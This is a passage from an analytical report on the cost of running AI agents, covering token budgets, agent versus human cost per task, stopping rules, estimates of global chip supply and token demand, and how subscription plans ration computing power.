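| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million → 10 million | 11.7 | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 → 5 million | 11.9 | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million → 10 million | 1.3 | 65.7% | 72.0% |
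| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | 16 million → 30 million | 0.3 | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 → 10 million | 0.3 | 50.1% | 78.4% |

Gains on the two software benchmarks were small partly because the usual budgets were already large. On HealthBench, though, even a budget hundreds of times larger hardly helped. On a separate set of hacking exercises, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens. The FrontierMath result rests on only twelve problems.

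The last column overstates the benefit of parallel runs for a user without a reliable way to check answers. It counts a task as solved if any of the ten runs got it right, but that user still has to work out which one did. The short runs also need enough tokens to make progress. On SWE-Bench Pro, ten runs did better than one only when the total budget reached 23 to 30 million tokens, while on Humanity's Last Exam about 219,000 was enough. Newer models gained less from parallel runs, and on FrontierMath the three newest did better with one long run. Parallel agents therefore suit short, independent attempts whose results are easy to check, and a single long run is the better starting point for work in which each step builds on the last.

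OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result is the extreme case of token use. In September 2026, the company's agents proved that the standard equations of fluid motion can produce infinite speeds. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the successful group of around 10,000 agents wrote about 130 billion output tokens in 88 hours, or roughly 13 million per agent.

OpenAI has not published an exact cost, but its executives put it in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Simon Willison, a software developer and blogger, calculated that the 300 billion output tokens OpenAI used across all the problems it attempted would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. The share for Navier–Stokes would be $6.5 million. Neither figure includes input tokens, and OpenAI pays the cost of running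 its own chips, not the list price.

OpenAI first spread its agents over several problems instead of committing all 10,000 to Navier–Stokes. One of these problems was an easier relative, the Euler equations, which about 100 agents solved in 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. A computer could also check the final proof, which made it much easier to choose among thousands of lines of work. Few businesses have a task worth millions of dollars, but the rest can follow the same sequence on a small scale by trying several approaches cheaply and then putting more money into the one that is working.

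### Agents compared with people

A person can also do the task, at their own cost per success. The July METR note describes a method by Erol and colleagues that assigns each task to the cheapest option, whether a model or a human expert.

METR (2026) estimated the budget at which people become better value than agents for speeding up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that volunteers had already improved many times. Based on two interviews, METR estimated that a skilled person needs about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500, to make a further 1% improvement. Agents made faster progress at first and then slowed down. A person with the same budget would have caught up at between zero and $3,000, depending on the model. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements, but GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 did not.

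The human figure is rough, and newer models may do better. Experiments accounted for 70–90% of the spending in most of these runs, so cheaper tokens would have saved little.

Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, ran 100 coding agents for a month at a cost of $1.3 million, or $13,000 each, according to The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator's $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost*. With optimisation, each would cost about $3,000 a month. At METR's rate of $150 an hour, an agent would have to replace 87 hours of skilled work a month to justify $13,000, or 20 hours to justify $3,000. This comparison leaves out the value of speed, although METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people.

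In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord asked whether agents become more expensive per hour of work as the tasks get longer. He defined an agent's hourly cost as the cost of attempting a task at the agent's 50% time horizon, divided by the hours a person would need for that task. He took the costs from a METR chart that showed how each model's horizon grew with spending.

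Every model had a point of best value, where its cost ranged from $0.40 an hour for Grok 4 to $40 for OpenAI's o3, compared with $120 for a human software engineer. Beyond that point, costs rose steeply. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. The longer task took a person 2.7 times as long, but running GPT-5 on it cost about 25 times as much. The models' costs are per attempt, and half of the attempts fail. Even if every retry had the same chance of success, a finished two-hour task would cost $480 with GPT-5 and $240 with a person.

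Ord also found that models with longer horizons tended to cost more per hour. He called this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially. The sample was small, he did not plot costs against release dates, and he suspected that the OpenAI costs were several times too high.

Long tasks also cost more with any one model for a simpler reason, which is that they fail more often. *Agent Economics* (2026) builds on an earlier analysis by Ord in which the chance of success falls exponentially with task length. An agent that succeeds half the time on one-hour tasks would succeed 25% of the time on two-hour tasks and 6% of the time on four-hour tasks. If each attempt costs $10 per hour of task length, a success costs an average of $20 for a one-hour task and $640 for a four-hour task. Splitting the four-hour task into four one-hour parts, and checking each before starting the next,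 would reduce the cost to $80 plus the cost of the checks.

The size of that saving depends on how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The curve METR fits to its data declines more slowly on long tasks. With $\beta = 1$, the agent would succeed 20% of the time on a four-hour task, and a success would cost $200. Splitting the task would still help if someone could check its parts separately.

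Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that Ord looked only at models that were the best available when they came out, and that the same result soon becomes much cheaper. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, roughly a ninth as many, but its tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell by a factor of about 3. Epoch AI estimated that the cost of a given level of performance falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. In September 2026, Roodman and Bye of Epoch AI put the fall in AI's price at a factor of 13 each year.

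Epoch AI acknowledged that its estimate may be too high for real work. Small models trained to imitate larger ones do especially well on benchmarks but tend to be less robust elsewhere. Models below a certain size may also be unable to work as capable general agents.

Ord and Epoch AI can both be right, because the hardest task an agent can manage may get more expensive each year while last year's hardest task gets cheaper. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) reach much the same conclusion in *The Price of Progress*. If costs fall by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, a buyer who can wait three months will pay 33–44% less for the same task.

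### When to stop a run

The money already spent on an agent's run can't be recovered, so the decision to continue should depend on what the next batch of tokens is likely to produce. The agent's software can't measure that directly. It has to rely on simple rules, each of which sometimes stops a run that should have continued.

A token cap limits the money lost on failed runs by ending a run after a set number of tokens or dollars. *Vero* (Ye et al.) found that failed runs usually cost more than successful ones. For GPT-5.5 at its highest setting, the median cost was $53 for failed runs and $43 for successful ones. Ten projects that no agent finished accounted for 23% of all spending.

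A cap can also cut off a run that is about to succeed. On FrontierMath, McFadyen and colleagues gained 11.7 points by allowing 10 million tokens instead of 1 million. The way to choose a cap is to let some trial runs continue well past the expected limit and see when they succeed. If 60 of 100 trial runs succeed before spending $5 and another 5 succeed between $5 and $10, raising the cap from $5 to $10 costs nearly $200 more, or almost $40 per additional success.

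The cap should also cover subagents. Anthropic's early research agents sometimes started 50 subagents for a simple question, and a separate limit on each would have done little to control the total. Anthropic added guidelines to the instructions: one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls for a simple fact, 2 to 4 subagents for a comparison, and more than 10 subagents for complex research. An agent can misjudge a question's category, so a cap is still needed.

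A time limit protects against an agent that hangs, but it controls token use poorly. Twenty subagents can use many tokens in ten minutes, while a single agent waiting an hour for a test to finish uses almost none and may lose all its work when the limit stops it. Waiting can still use resources on the machine that runs the model. *Energy per Successful Goal* (2026) found in its experiments that a call that waited for its timeout used up to 4.27 times as much energy as a task that succeeded at once.

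A **progress check** lets the program stop an agent when some measure, such as the number of tests passed, stops improving. This fails when the measure doesn't show the agent's progress. On the METR chart that Ord used, some models' results stayed flat for a long time and then jumped because the models didn't give their answers until the very end. A progress check might have stopped them before then.

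It is also common to see progress where there is little or none. In METR's NanoGPT runs, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to be improving, but the gains disappeared when METR measured them again. An agent can also keep a count rising by doing the easy parts, as the weaker agents did in *Vero*. The measure should track the hardest part of the job, with repeated measurements if the results are noisy.

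**Loop detection.** McFadyen and colleagues ended a run when a separate model judged three answers in a row to be equivalent. Most unsolved runs on FrontierMath, SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench ended this way, long before they used up their tokens. But the judging model can mistake a small but important correction for a repeat.

A search for consecutive repeats can miss a loop whose steps look different. In one *Vero* run, Claude Opus 4.8 tried to prove the same intermediate result in 16 separate files, changing the proof each time and working on other things in between. The agent needed this result only because it had written its own version of a function, and it could have avoided the problem by changing that function. Counting how often an agent returns to the same goal would catch this kind of loop, but it could also lead to stopping an agent whose next attempt would have worked.

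A limit does less damage if the program pauses the run instead of ending it. Anthropic's research system saves regular checkpoints so that an agent can resume after an error, and the same method works when an agent reaches a limit. A person can then review the work and decide whether to pay for more. Even if the cache expires during the pause, resuming a long run near its end costs far less than starting again.

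## Estimating world demand for agent computing, and the supply

Every agent draws on the same stock of chips, so the price of a run and the wait for it depend on what everyone else is running. Whether the stock is large enough depends on how many tokens the chips can produce and how many tokens people would buy at current prices. Both numbers have to be estimated, which Epoch AI attempted in its May 2026 article on a possible compute crunch, the source of the Kimi example above. It estimated that demand was growing about 10 times a year and supply 3.4 times, and concluded that a shortage was near or had already begun. Epoch AI notes that articles in this series give their authors' views, not necessarily the organisation's.

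### What the chips could produce

The estimate covers two Nvidia chips. By the end of 2025 Nvidia had sold about 1.9 million GB200s and 1.5 million GB300s, enough to fill 48,000 racks of 72 chips each. Together the two chips made up roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power.

Epoch AI assumed that all of these racks run Kimi K2.6 and that every user gets at least 35 tokens a second. Each request produces 1,000 tokens of output. The input is 8,000 tokens for general use and either 25,000 or 128,000 for agents. The 25,000 figure is close to measured averages for coding requests.

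For a batch of $B$ users with 8,000 tokens of input each, the calculations take about $1.5B$ milliseconds, two thirds of it for prefill. Moving the data takes about $869 + 0.5B$ milliseconds, nearly all of it during decode. Since one batch's prefill can overlap another's decode, the cycle takes as long as the slower of the two:

$$t_{\text{cycle}} = \max(1.5B,\ 869 + 0.5B)\ \text{ms}$$

The rack produces $1{,}000B$ tokens per cycle. This works out to about 109,000 tokens a second with 100 users and about 667,000 with 869. Increasing the batch beyond 869 users only makes everyone wait longer.

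The full estimate also includes speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. This saves memory reads but not calculations, so it helps most when batches are small. With these refinements, the theoretical output of a GB200 rack is a little over 600,000 tokens a second.

Real systems are slower than the calculation predicts, and Epoch AI lowered the figure to 400,000 after fitting the calculation to the 111 benchmark runs. The uncorrected calculation had overestimated the benchmark results by a factor of five on average, though by less for the systems with the highest output. The corrected figure is still an extrapolation, because even those systems were much smaller than a full rack.

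The world totals are the per-rack figures multiplied by the number of racks and adjusted for the faster GB300s. The last column is the output multiplied by the number of input tokens per output token.

| Input per request | Output tokens per second | Input tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 160 billion |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 150 billion |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 64 billion |

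When the input grows from 8,000 to 25,000 tokens, the chips still process nearly as many input tokens per second. Output falls because there is three times as much input to process before each reply. From 25,000 to 128,000 tokens, the input grows fivefold but output falls by a factor of 12, because the chips also process input less than half as fast. They slow down because the work of relating tokens to one another grows with the square of the context length, from a small part of the calculation in a short context to most of it in a very long one.

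Several assumptions could change the totals by a large factor. The estimate leaves out the other 60% of the world's AI computing power, which includes Google's chips and older Nvidia models. But it also assumes that every GB200 and GB300 serves a language model, although companies use them for training too. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, much of the world's capacity is outside the top labs, and some of it runs recommendation systems, image generators and biology models.

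The number of tokens the chips can produce also depends on the size of the model. Kimi K2.6 costs $4 per million output tokens, and GPT-5.5 cost 7.5 times as much. Epoch AI guesses that half of OpenAI's price is gross margin and that Kimi's maker sells close to cost. If so, a GPT-5.5 token costs nearly four times as much to produce. With 25,000 tokens of input, the same chips could then produce only about 1.6 billion GPT-5.5 tokens a second, instead of 6 billion.

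### What people would use

Epoch AI estimates demand at 200 million to 4 billion output tokens a second. It bases this range on what software engineers might use and checks it against two counts of current traffic.

**Tokens already served.** Google said in May that it was processing about 1.2 billion tokens a second across its products. That probably includes input, so output would be around 130 million tokens a second. Exponential View, a technology newsletter, put the total for all providers at 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, or about 5 billion a second, again mostly input. The chips could serve all of this by running a Kimi-sized model at short and medium context lengths. But these figures are a poor measure of demand because they omit the usage that limits and high prices prevent. They also count tokens from small, cheap models together with those from large ones.

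**Use by software engineers.** The world has about 30 million software engineers, and 47% of developers in a 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a programming forum, used AI daily, which makes 14 million people. Epoch AI calculated how many tokens they would use if they all matched the heaviest corporate users. The low end of its range is based on Meta, whose 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month. That is about a million output tokens per person per day if there are 25 input tokens for each output token. The high end is based on Apple, which reportedly lets some engineers spend up to $300 a day on tokens, enough to buy 25 million output tokens a day from Kimi K2.6.

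The high end is too high as a measure of demand at current prices. The $300 is the most that some of Apple's engineers may spend, not their average spending. If 14 million engineers each spent that much every working day, the bill would exceed $1 trillion a year. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spends close to $40 billion a year on all its computing, based on the third quarter of 2026. The conversion from dollars to tokens also assumes that Apple's engineers would use Kimi. At the prices of Claude Opus 4.7, $300 buys 5 million output tokens, and the high end drops from 4 billion to about 800 million tokens a second.

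The low end may be too low. Meta's average covers all its employees, and its engineers presumably use more than its recruiters. Neither figure includes office workers or consumers, and both predate the always-on agents of late 2026.

Comparing the two ranges also mixes different input lengths. Demand exceeds supply only at 128,000 tokens of input, where the chips can produce 500 million tokens a second, but the demand figures assume 25,000 tokens of input. Meta's 60 trillion tokens are mostly input, so if its requests had been 128,000 tokens long, they would have contained about a fifth as much output. The world's engineers would then need about 30 million output tokens a second, or 6% of supply. The high estimate of demand would also fall, because more of the $300 would be spent on input. The May figures are therefore weak evidence that the world was already short of chips. The case for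 a shortage depends mainly on how fast demand and supply are growing.

### What caching changes

The supply estimate treats every request as a single turn, so the chips have to process all 128,000 input tokens from the beginning, a simplification Epoch AI acknowledges. Agents with a working cache avoid most of this processing. In the AgentX test described earlier, about 92% of input came from a cache. AI Central's *What is Prompt Caching, Anyway?* cites a lower figure of 77% for all input sent to Claude through Anthropic's API, which the company Requesty measured in April 2026. The demand side of the May estimate does account for caching, since the Apple conversion assumes that 80% of input is cached.

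If a share $r$ of the context is in the cache, prefill has to run only the remaining $1-r$ of the tokens through the model's weights. The work of relating tokens to one another falls less, to $1-r^2$ of the original, because the new tokens come at the end and each must be related to every token before it. With 92% of the context cached, these shares are 8% and 15%, so prefill takes roughly a seventh to a twelfth of the computation it would need without the cache.

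Decode gets no such saving, because the rack still reads the agent's whole 4.5-gigabyte cache for each token it writes. At 30% of its rated memory speed, a rack reads about 173 terabytes a second, enough for about 38,000 output tokens. Across 48,000 racks, that is about 1.8 billion tokens a second, between three and four times the single-turn estimate. Speculative decoding would raise this rough ceiling, because one reading of the cache can yield several tokens, while reading the weights and doing the remaining prefill would lower it. Caching probably multiplies the supply for long-context agents by a single-digit number, much less than the cached share alone suggests.

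The gain also depends on having enough memory to hold the caches. A GB200 rack has 13.4 terabytes of fast memory, which holds the model and about 2,900 contexts of 128,000 tokens. An agent waiting for a test to finish occupies its share of that memory without producing anything. SemiAnalysis notes that long conversations force providers to move caches to slower memory, and that they must do so efficiently. Chen, Flansburg and Krasnov, in *超大規模言語モデルを動かすための基盤構築*, describe how Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, raised the cached share of its heaviest internal users' input from 60% to 80% at peak times. This halved the input needing full prefill and let Cloudflare serve considerably more requests.

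### How fast capacity for agents is growing

In November 2026 Epoch AI published a measure of supply designed for agents. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li compared all the AI chips sold up to the second quarter of 2026 with all those sold up to a year earlier. Their total capacity for agent work grew by a factor of 4.6, while their total peak speed in 8-bit calculations, a standard measure of computing power, grew by a factor of 2.6.

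The Russian site iXBT reports in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) that the total power of AI chips grew 4.6-fold in a year. The measure used, the Inference Performance Index, estimates how many agent requests a chip can serve at once when each request has 262,000 tokens already in the cache and about 1,000 new ones. The result therefore depends on a chip's calculating speed, the size and speed of its memory, and how quickly it exchanges data with other chips. Allowing for uncertainty about which chips companies bought, the 90% range for the growth is 4.2-fold to 5.1-fold.

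Most of the difference between 4.6 and 2.6 comes from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200 and GB300. Blackwell chips supplied about 73% of agent capacity but only half of peak calculating speed. By the index, one GB300 can do the agent work of eight H200s, the older Nvidia chips it replaces.

The index measures potential output and doesn't account for how well software uses the hardware. When Epoch AI tested the GB300 with Kimi K3, the chip reached about half the predicted output. If every chip fell short by the same proportion, the growth rate would not change. But if software for the newest chips is less mature than software for older chips, capacity has grown by less than 4.6 times so far, and some of the growth will come later as the software improves.

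Growth is also likely to slow. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agent capacity as those sold a year earlier. A total can't keep growing faster than the amounts added to it, so if additions continue at that pace, growth in the total will fall towards 3.3 times a year. The next generation of chips also brings a smaller improvement. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, Nvidia's VR200 should have about 2.2 times the agent capacity of a GB300. Growth in ordinary computing power has already slowed. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that quarterly additions have grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from about 6 times in 2023.

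The November measure removes the single-turn assumption and gives a higher estimate of supply growth than the May article's 3.4 times a year. The new estimate is still less than half of the tenfold growth that Epoch AI assumed for demand, so the conclusion that demand will overtake supply still holds if the tenfold figure is right.

### How fast demand is growing

Google's announcements make the tenfold figure doubtful. Heffernan's *Industrialising Intelligence* lists monthly totals of 9.7 trillion tokens in May 2024, 480 trillion in May 2025, 980 trillion in July 2025, 1.3 quadrillion in October 2025 and 3.2 quadrillion in May 2026. The total grew nearly 50-fold in the first year and 6.7-fold in the second. From July 2025 onward, it grew at a rate of only about fourfold a year. However, Google is only one company, and its token count includes a lot of search, so agent use could be growing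 faster than its total.

Use is growing far faster among the keenest users. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at public prices, has recently doubled about every month. At that rate, it would grow about 4,000-fold in a year. These researchers have early access to the best agents and don't pay for them, so their use may show what others will want later but can't be projected onto the whole market.

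The growth rates and the starting levels together determine when demand catches up. If supply starts at $S$ and demand at $D$, and they grow by factors of $g_S$ and $g_D$ a year, demand catches up after

$$t = \frac{\ln(S/D)}{\ln(g_D/g_S)}\ \text{years}$$

The table starts from the supply of 6 billion tokens a second at 25,000 tokens of input. Demand growth of 4.5 times a year is close to Google's since mid-2025.

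| Demand growth | Supply growth | Starting from 4 billion | Starting from 200 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10× | 3.4× | 5 months | 3.2 years |
| 10× | 4.6× | 6 months | 4.4 years |
| 4.5× | 3.4× | 17 months | 12 years |
| 4.5× | 4.6× | never | never |

The revision to supply growth makes only a modest difference as long as demand grows tenfold. The starting level of demand and its growth rate matter much more, and the evidence for them is the weakest.

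Actual purchases don't show how much computing AI companies want. Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's spending on computing is quadrupling each year and OpenAI's is tripling, close to the growth in supply. One would expect this whether the companies are buying everything they need or want much more and are buying whatever they can get.

### Agents and people on OpenRouter

The best-known comparison of use by agents and by people comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to hundreds of models through one account. In August 2026, agents on OpenRouter used 7.3 trillion tokens a day, about five times as many as the 1.4 trillion used by people. Agents had overtaken people only in February. Over the next six months, agents' use grew 14-fold and people's grew 2.8-fold, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*. By late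 September, Heffernan reports, agents used about seven times as many tokens as people.

OpenRouter doesn't know whether a person or an agent sent a request, so it classifies each customer's access key as agent, human or mixed. It does this with a score based on seven signals, such as the frequency of tool calls and the time between requests. The mixed group grew 4.7 times over the same six months, and assigning it differently would change the ratio.

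Most of the agents' tokens are also repeats. Tom's Hardware cites the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) as saying that more than 85% are cached, while Assodigitale's *OpenRouter* (2026) puts the share at nearly 70%. If a cached token costs a tenth as much as a new one, the agents' 7.3 trillion tokens cost as much as 1.7 trillion new ones at the higher share, or 2.7 trillion at the lower. Agents use about five times as many tokens as people, who use 1.4 trillion, but the agents' tokens would cost only 1.2 to 1.9 times as much. This assumes that people's tokens are all new; if some are cached, the cost gap is wider. Agents' use of chip memory does not shrink in the same way, because a provider has to hold the repeated text whatever it charges for it.

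OpenRouter also handles a small part of the market. Its operating chief, Chris Clark, put its share at roughly 1% of global inference when it was processing about 28 trillion tokens a week, according to *Agents Just Passed Humans in Token Usage*. By late September it was processing 164 trillion a week. That would be about 5% of the world total Exponential View had estimated earlier in the year, and a smaller share of the September total, which had grown since that estimate.

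OpenRouter's traffic isn't typical either. Hindustan Times' *The rise of the AI marketplace* notes that cheap models from three Chinese developers dominate it. OnlyCFO's *The Current State of AI Tokenomics*, written with OpenRouter's head of insights, puts models with freely downloadable weights at about 60% of tokens but 26% of spending. Chatbot users are probably underrepresented because they mostly use the maker's own app, but so are companies that buy agents directly from Anthropic or OpenAI. a16z, which has publicised the comparison, has also invested in OpenRouter. The data are good evidence that agents' use is growing much faster than people's among developers who shop around for models, but they can't establish the worldwide ratio of agents' use to people's.

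### Forecasts to 2030

Goldman Sachs' *AI Agents Forecast to Boost Tech Cash Flow as Usage Soars* (2026) predicts that token use will rise 24-fold between 2026 and 2030, to 120 quadrillion a month. At that rate, use would multiply by only about 2.2 each year. If it grew tenfold each year, it would rise 24-fold in less than 17 months.

Part of the gap comes from the starting point. The forecast implies about 5 quadrillion tokens a month in 2026, while Exponential View's count comes to 13 quadrillion. Google alone was processing more than 3 quadrillion by May. Starting from 13 quadrillion, the forecast implies only ninefold growth in four years.

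The methods also differ. Epoch AI projected what would happen if recent growth continued. Goldman Sachs simulated common uses, such as booking travel and answering customers' calls, counted the tokens, and multiplied by how many people and companies it expects to adopt agents. It cautiously assumes that 12% of knowledge workers will use agents in 2030 and 37% in 2040. Its forecast can miss uses that it didn't simulate, and dates from May, before the launches of Grok Bot, Muse and Dots. Epoch AI's projection could overestimate demand, because it doesn't account for growth slowing once everyone who wants an agent has one.

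The two growth rates could both be correct. If use grew tenfold in the first year and 34% a year for the next three years, it would grow 24-fold in total. The difference between the two rates is how soon growth slows down.

The difference matters a lot to anyone building data centres. If supply grew 3.4 times a year, it would increase 134-fold over the same four years. A 24-fold rise in tokens would require far less than that, unless contexts or models became much larger. However, Goldman Sachs expects a chip shortage for the next 12 to 18 months, and thinks chipmakers could catch up in about two years.

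Goldman Sachs, an investment bank, uses the forecast to argue that the big cloud companies' profit margins will improve. Any interest the bank has in AI investment paying off would favour a high forecast, so it doesn't explain why this one is so much lower than the recent trend.

Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives an upper bound of nearly 2 billion on the number of agents the chips could support in the near future, if all the agents run on cheap models. The chips could support far fewer agents running on the strongest models.

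### Whether cheaper tokens raise total spending

The rebound argument holds that cheaper tokens make a shortage worse, because people find so many new uses for them that total spending goes up. The economist William Stanley Jevons made the same argument about coal in the nineteenth century, and investors in AI often cite him.

Spending is price times quantity, so it rises only if

$$\frac{Q_{\text{new}}}{Q_{\text{old}}} > \frac{P_{\text{old}}}{P_{\text{new}}}$$

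If the price of a token halves, total spending rises only if people use more than twice as many tokens. If use rises by 80%, spending falls by 10%. Likewise, when a provider needs half as much computing power per token, total use of computing power rises only if the number of tokens more than doubles.

Goldman Sachs says that the cost of producing a token is falling by 60–70% a year. At that rate, the number of tokens produced would have to multiply by 2.5 to 3.3 each year to keep the total cost from falling. Goldman Sachs forecasts that it will multiply by 2.2, so producing all the world's tokens would cost less each year unless the fall in cost per token slows down.

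Recent data look much more favourable to the rebound argument. According to OnlyCFO, OpenRouter's average price per million tokens fell from $0.77 in January 2025 to $0.14 in late September 2026, while weekly volume rose from half a trillion tokens to 164 trillion. The price fell by a factor of 5.5 and use grew by a factor of about 330, so weekly spending rose from roughly $385,000 to $23 million. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) shows a similar pattern for July alone among companies that send requests through Vercel's gateway. Spending grew 37% while the price per token fell 13.6%, so use grew by about 59%.

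But the lower price did not necessarily cause the higher use. Models improved over the same period, and both platforms gained customers who had previously bought tokens elsewhere. Switching from a chatbot to an agent also raises the volume and lowers the average price, even if list prices don't change, because agents send huge numbers of cached tokens. a16z's *Jevons or Bust*, an investor's case for the rebound, reports that one of the jumps in OpenRouter's traffic came almost entirely from a single new xAI model. That suggests people were responding to a new product at least as much as to a lower price.

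Some customers are also using low prices to spend less. Companies cap their employees' tokens and send simple work to cheap models, according to Hindustan Times. In the previous section's examples, checking the work often cost more than the run. Cheaper tokens won't do much for demand in jobs where checking costs more, until checking gets cheaper too.

Rental prices for chips are a better test of scarcity than prices per token, because an hour on an H200 is the same product whichever model runs on it and however much of the input is cached. Newer chips do several times as much agent work, so the rent for an H200 should fall steadily as they arrive. If it stays flat or rises, buyers are probably short of capacity. Even then, the cause could be a shortage of electricity or data-centre space, or a lab's need for training, rather than a rebound in the use of agents.

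Other signs from late 2026 suggest that hardware is still scarce. Epoch AI's *AI chips* said in November that demand for the chips "continues to outstrip supply". Tom's Hardware reports that Micron, a memory maker, expects shortages of memory and storage to get worse in 2027 and 2028. The shortage is consistent with the rebound argument, although total spending can also rise because the agents got better.

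Electricity may become as much of a limit as chips. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports that by January 2026 the world's AI chips needed more than 10 gigawatts, about twice as much as New York City uses. Goldman Sachs' *What to expect from AI in 2026* forecasts that the power consumption of all data centres will rise by 175% between 2023 and 2030, or about 16% a year. For agent capacity to keep growing several-fold each year, most of the growth has to come from doing more work per watt or from taking power away from other uses. NVIDIA, which sells both chips, claims that the GB300 can run up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as the H200, but this is a best case, based on one model and one benchmark. If the next generations of chips bring smaller improvements, the number of agents the world can run will depend more on how quickly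 power plants and grid connections can be built.

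## Rationing computing power among customers and products

When customers' agents need more computing power than a company has, or more than the customers' fees cover, the company has to decide whose work to run. Most personal agents come with a flat monthly subscription, which makes the problem worse because a subscriber pays the same for one run as for a hundred.

### Why a flat subscription fails

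A person using a chatbot has to read each reply and type the next message, which limits how much computing power they can use in a month. Agents remove that limit, since someone can start ten jobs before going to bed. On a flat-rate plan, the tenth job costs nothing extra, so the user has no reason to leave out a job of little value.

Suppose a company has 1,000 subscribers at $20 a month. Of these, 950 mostly chat, and each costs the company $5 in computing power. The other 50 each run 100 agent tasks a month at $4 a task. The company takes in $20,000 and spends

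$$950 \times \$5 + 50 \times \$400 = \$24{,}750$$

The heavy users make up 5% of subscribers and account for 81% of the cost. If a tenth of the light users started using agents as much as the heavy users do, the monthly cost would rise to about $62,000, and the loss would grow because revenue would not change.

The table shows what some common remedies would do. It assumes that 200 light users cancel if the price rises to $30, that heavy users run 50 tasks if they must pay for the last 25, and that the cheaper model costs a seventh as much per task.

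| Policy | Runs per heavy user | Revenue | Computing cost | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat $20 | 100 | $20,000 | $24,750 | −$4,750 |
| Flat $30 | 100 | $24,000 | $23,750 | +$250 |
| $20 with an allowance of 25 runs | 25 | $20,000 | $9,750 | +$10,250 |
| $20 with 25 runs, then $5 a run | 50 | $26,250 | $14,750 | +$11,500 |
| $20 with 80% of agent runs on a cheaper model | 100 | $20,000 | $11,040 | +$8,960 |

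### Higher prices

Raising the flat price works badly because light users, who account for little of the cost, have the most reason to leave. In the example, if another 100 of them cancelled at $30, the company would lose money again. Insurers call this adverse selection. Each low-cost customer who leaves raises the average cost of serving those who remain.

AI companies have instead sold larger allowances at higher prices. In April 2026 OpenAI added a $100 plan that allowed five times as much use of its coding agent Codex as the $20 Plus plan, alongside a $200 plan that allowed 20 times as much, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Adds New $100/Month ChatGPT Subscription Tier for Heavier Codex Use* (2026). Anthropic had plans at the same three prices. OpenAI's $100 plan cost the same per unit of use as Plus, but its $200 plan cost half as much, so the heaviest users got a discount even though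 computing power was scarce.

OpenAI tried to end the discount that autumn. On 10 September it suspended new sign-ups for the $200 plan because it could not keep up with demand, according to Entrevue's *Quand OpenAI écoute ses abonnés et augmente les quotas Pro*. It then announced that from 30 October the plan would include only ten times the Plus allowance, still for $200. Existing subscribers would get a one-off credit for $2,500 of usage, according to Clubic's *OpenAI renonce à réduire l'usage de ChatGPT Pro*. The cut would have made the price per unit the same as on Plus.

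Subscribers protested, and OpenAI cancelled the cut the day before it was due. It also reopened the $200 plan and doubled the allowances of the $100 plan and a new $500 plan. Plus subscribers got no increase, according to OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers*. It is hard for a company to cut heavy users' allowances, even though these users are expensive to serve, because they pay the most and notice a cut at once.

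### Usage allowances

An allowance limits how much each subscriber can use in a given period. Codex and ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's agent for office tasks, share one allowance. Plus subscribers have both a weekly limit and a five-hour limit. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads engineering for ChatGPT, said in a post quoted by 9to5Mac that the five-hour limit spreads the load on OpenAI's computers, which lets the company keep the weekly allowance generous. He said it also stops casual users from accidentally using a whole week's allowance at once. The more expensive Pro plans, which start at $100, have no five-hour limit, so OpenAI spreads the load mainly by restricting Plus subscribers.

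Customers cannot easily predict how much work their allowance covers. OpenAI estimates that a Plus subscriber can send 5 to 45 messages in five hours with GPT-6 Astra, or 350 to 3,000 with the much smaller GPT-6 Luna. The allowance covers about 70 times as many messages with Luna, but even for a single model the top of the estimate is about nine times the bottom, and failed tasks also use up the allowance.

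OpenAI planned to combine the usage allowances for ChatGPT and Codex on its Plus, Pro and Business plans from December 2026. Instant chat, the quick mode for ordinary questions, would not count toward the combined allowance. According to Business Today, OpenAI said it did not expect most users to wait for a reset more often than before, and users who ran out could wait, upgrade or buy credits.

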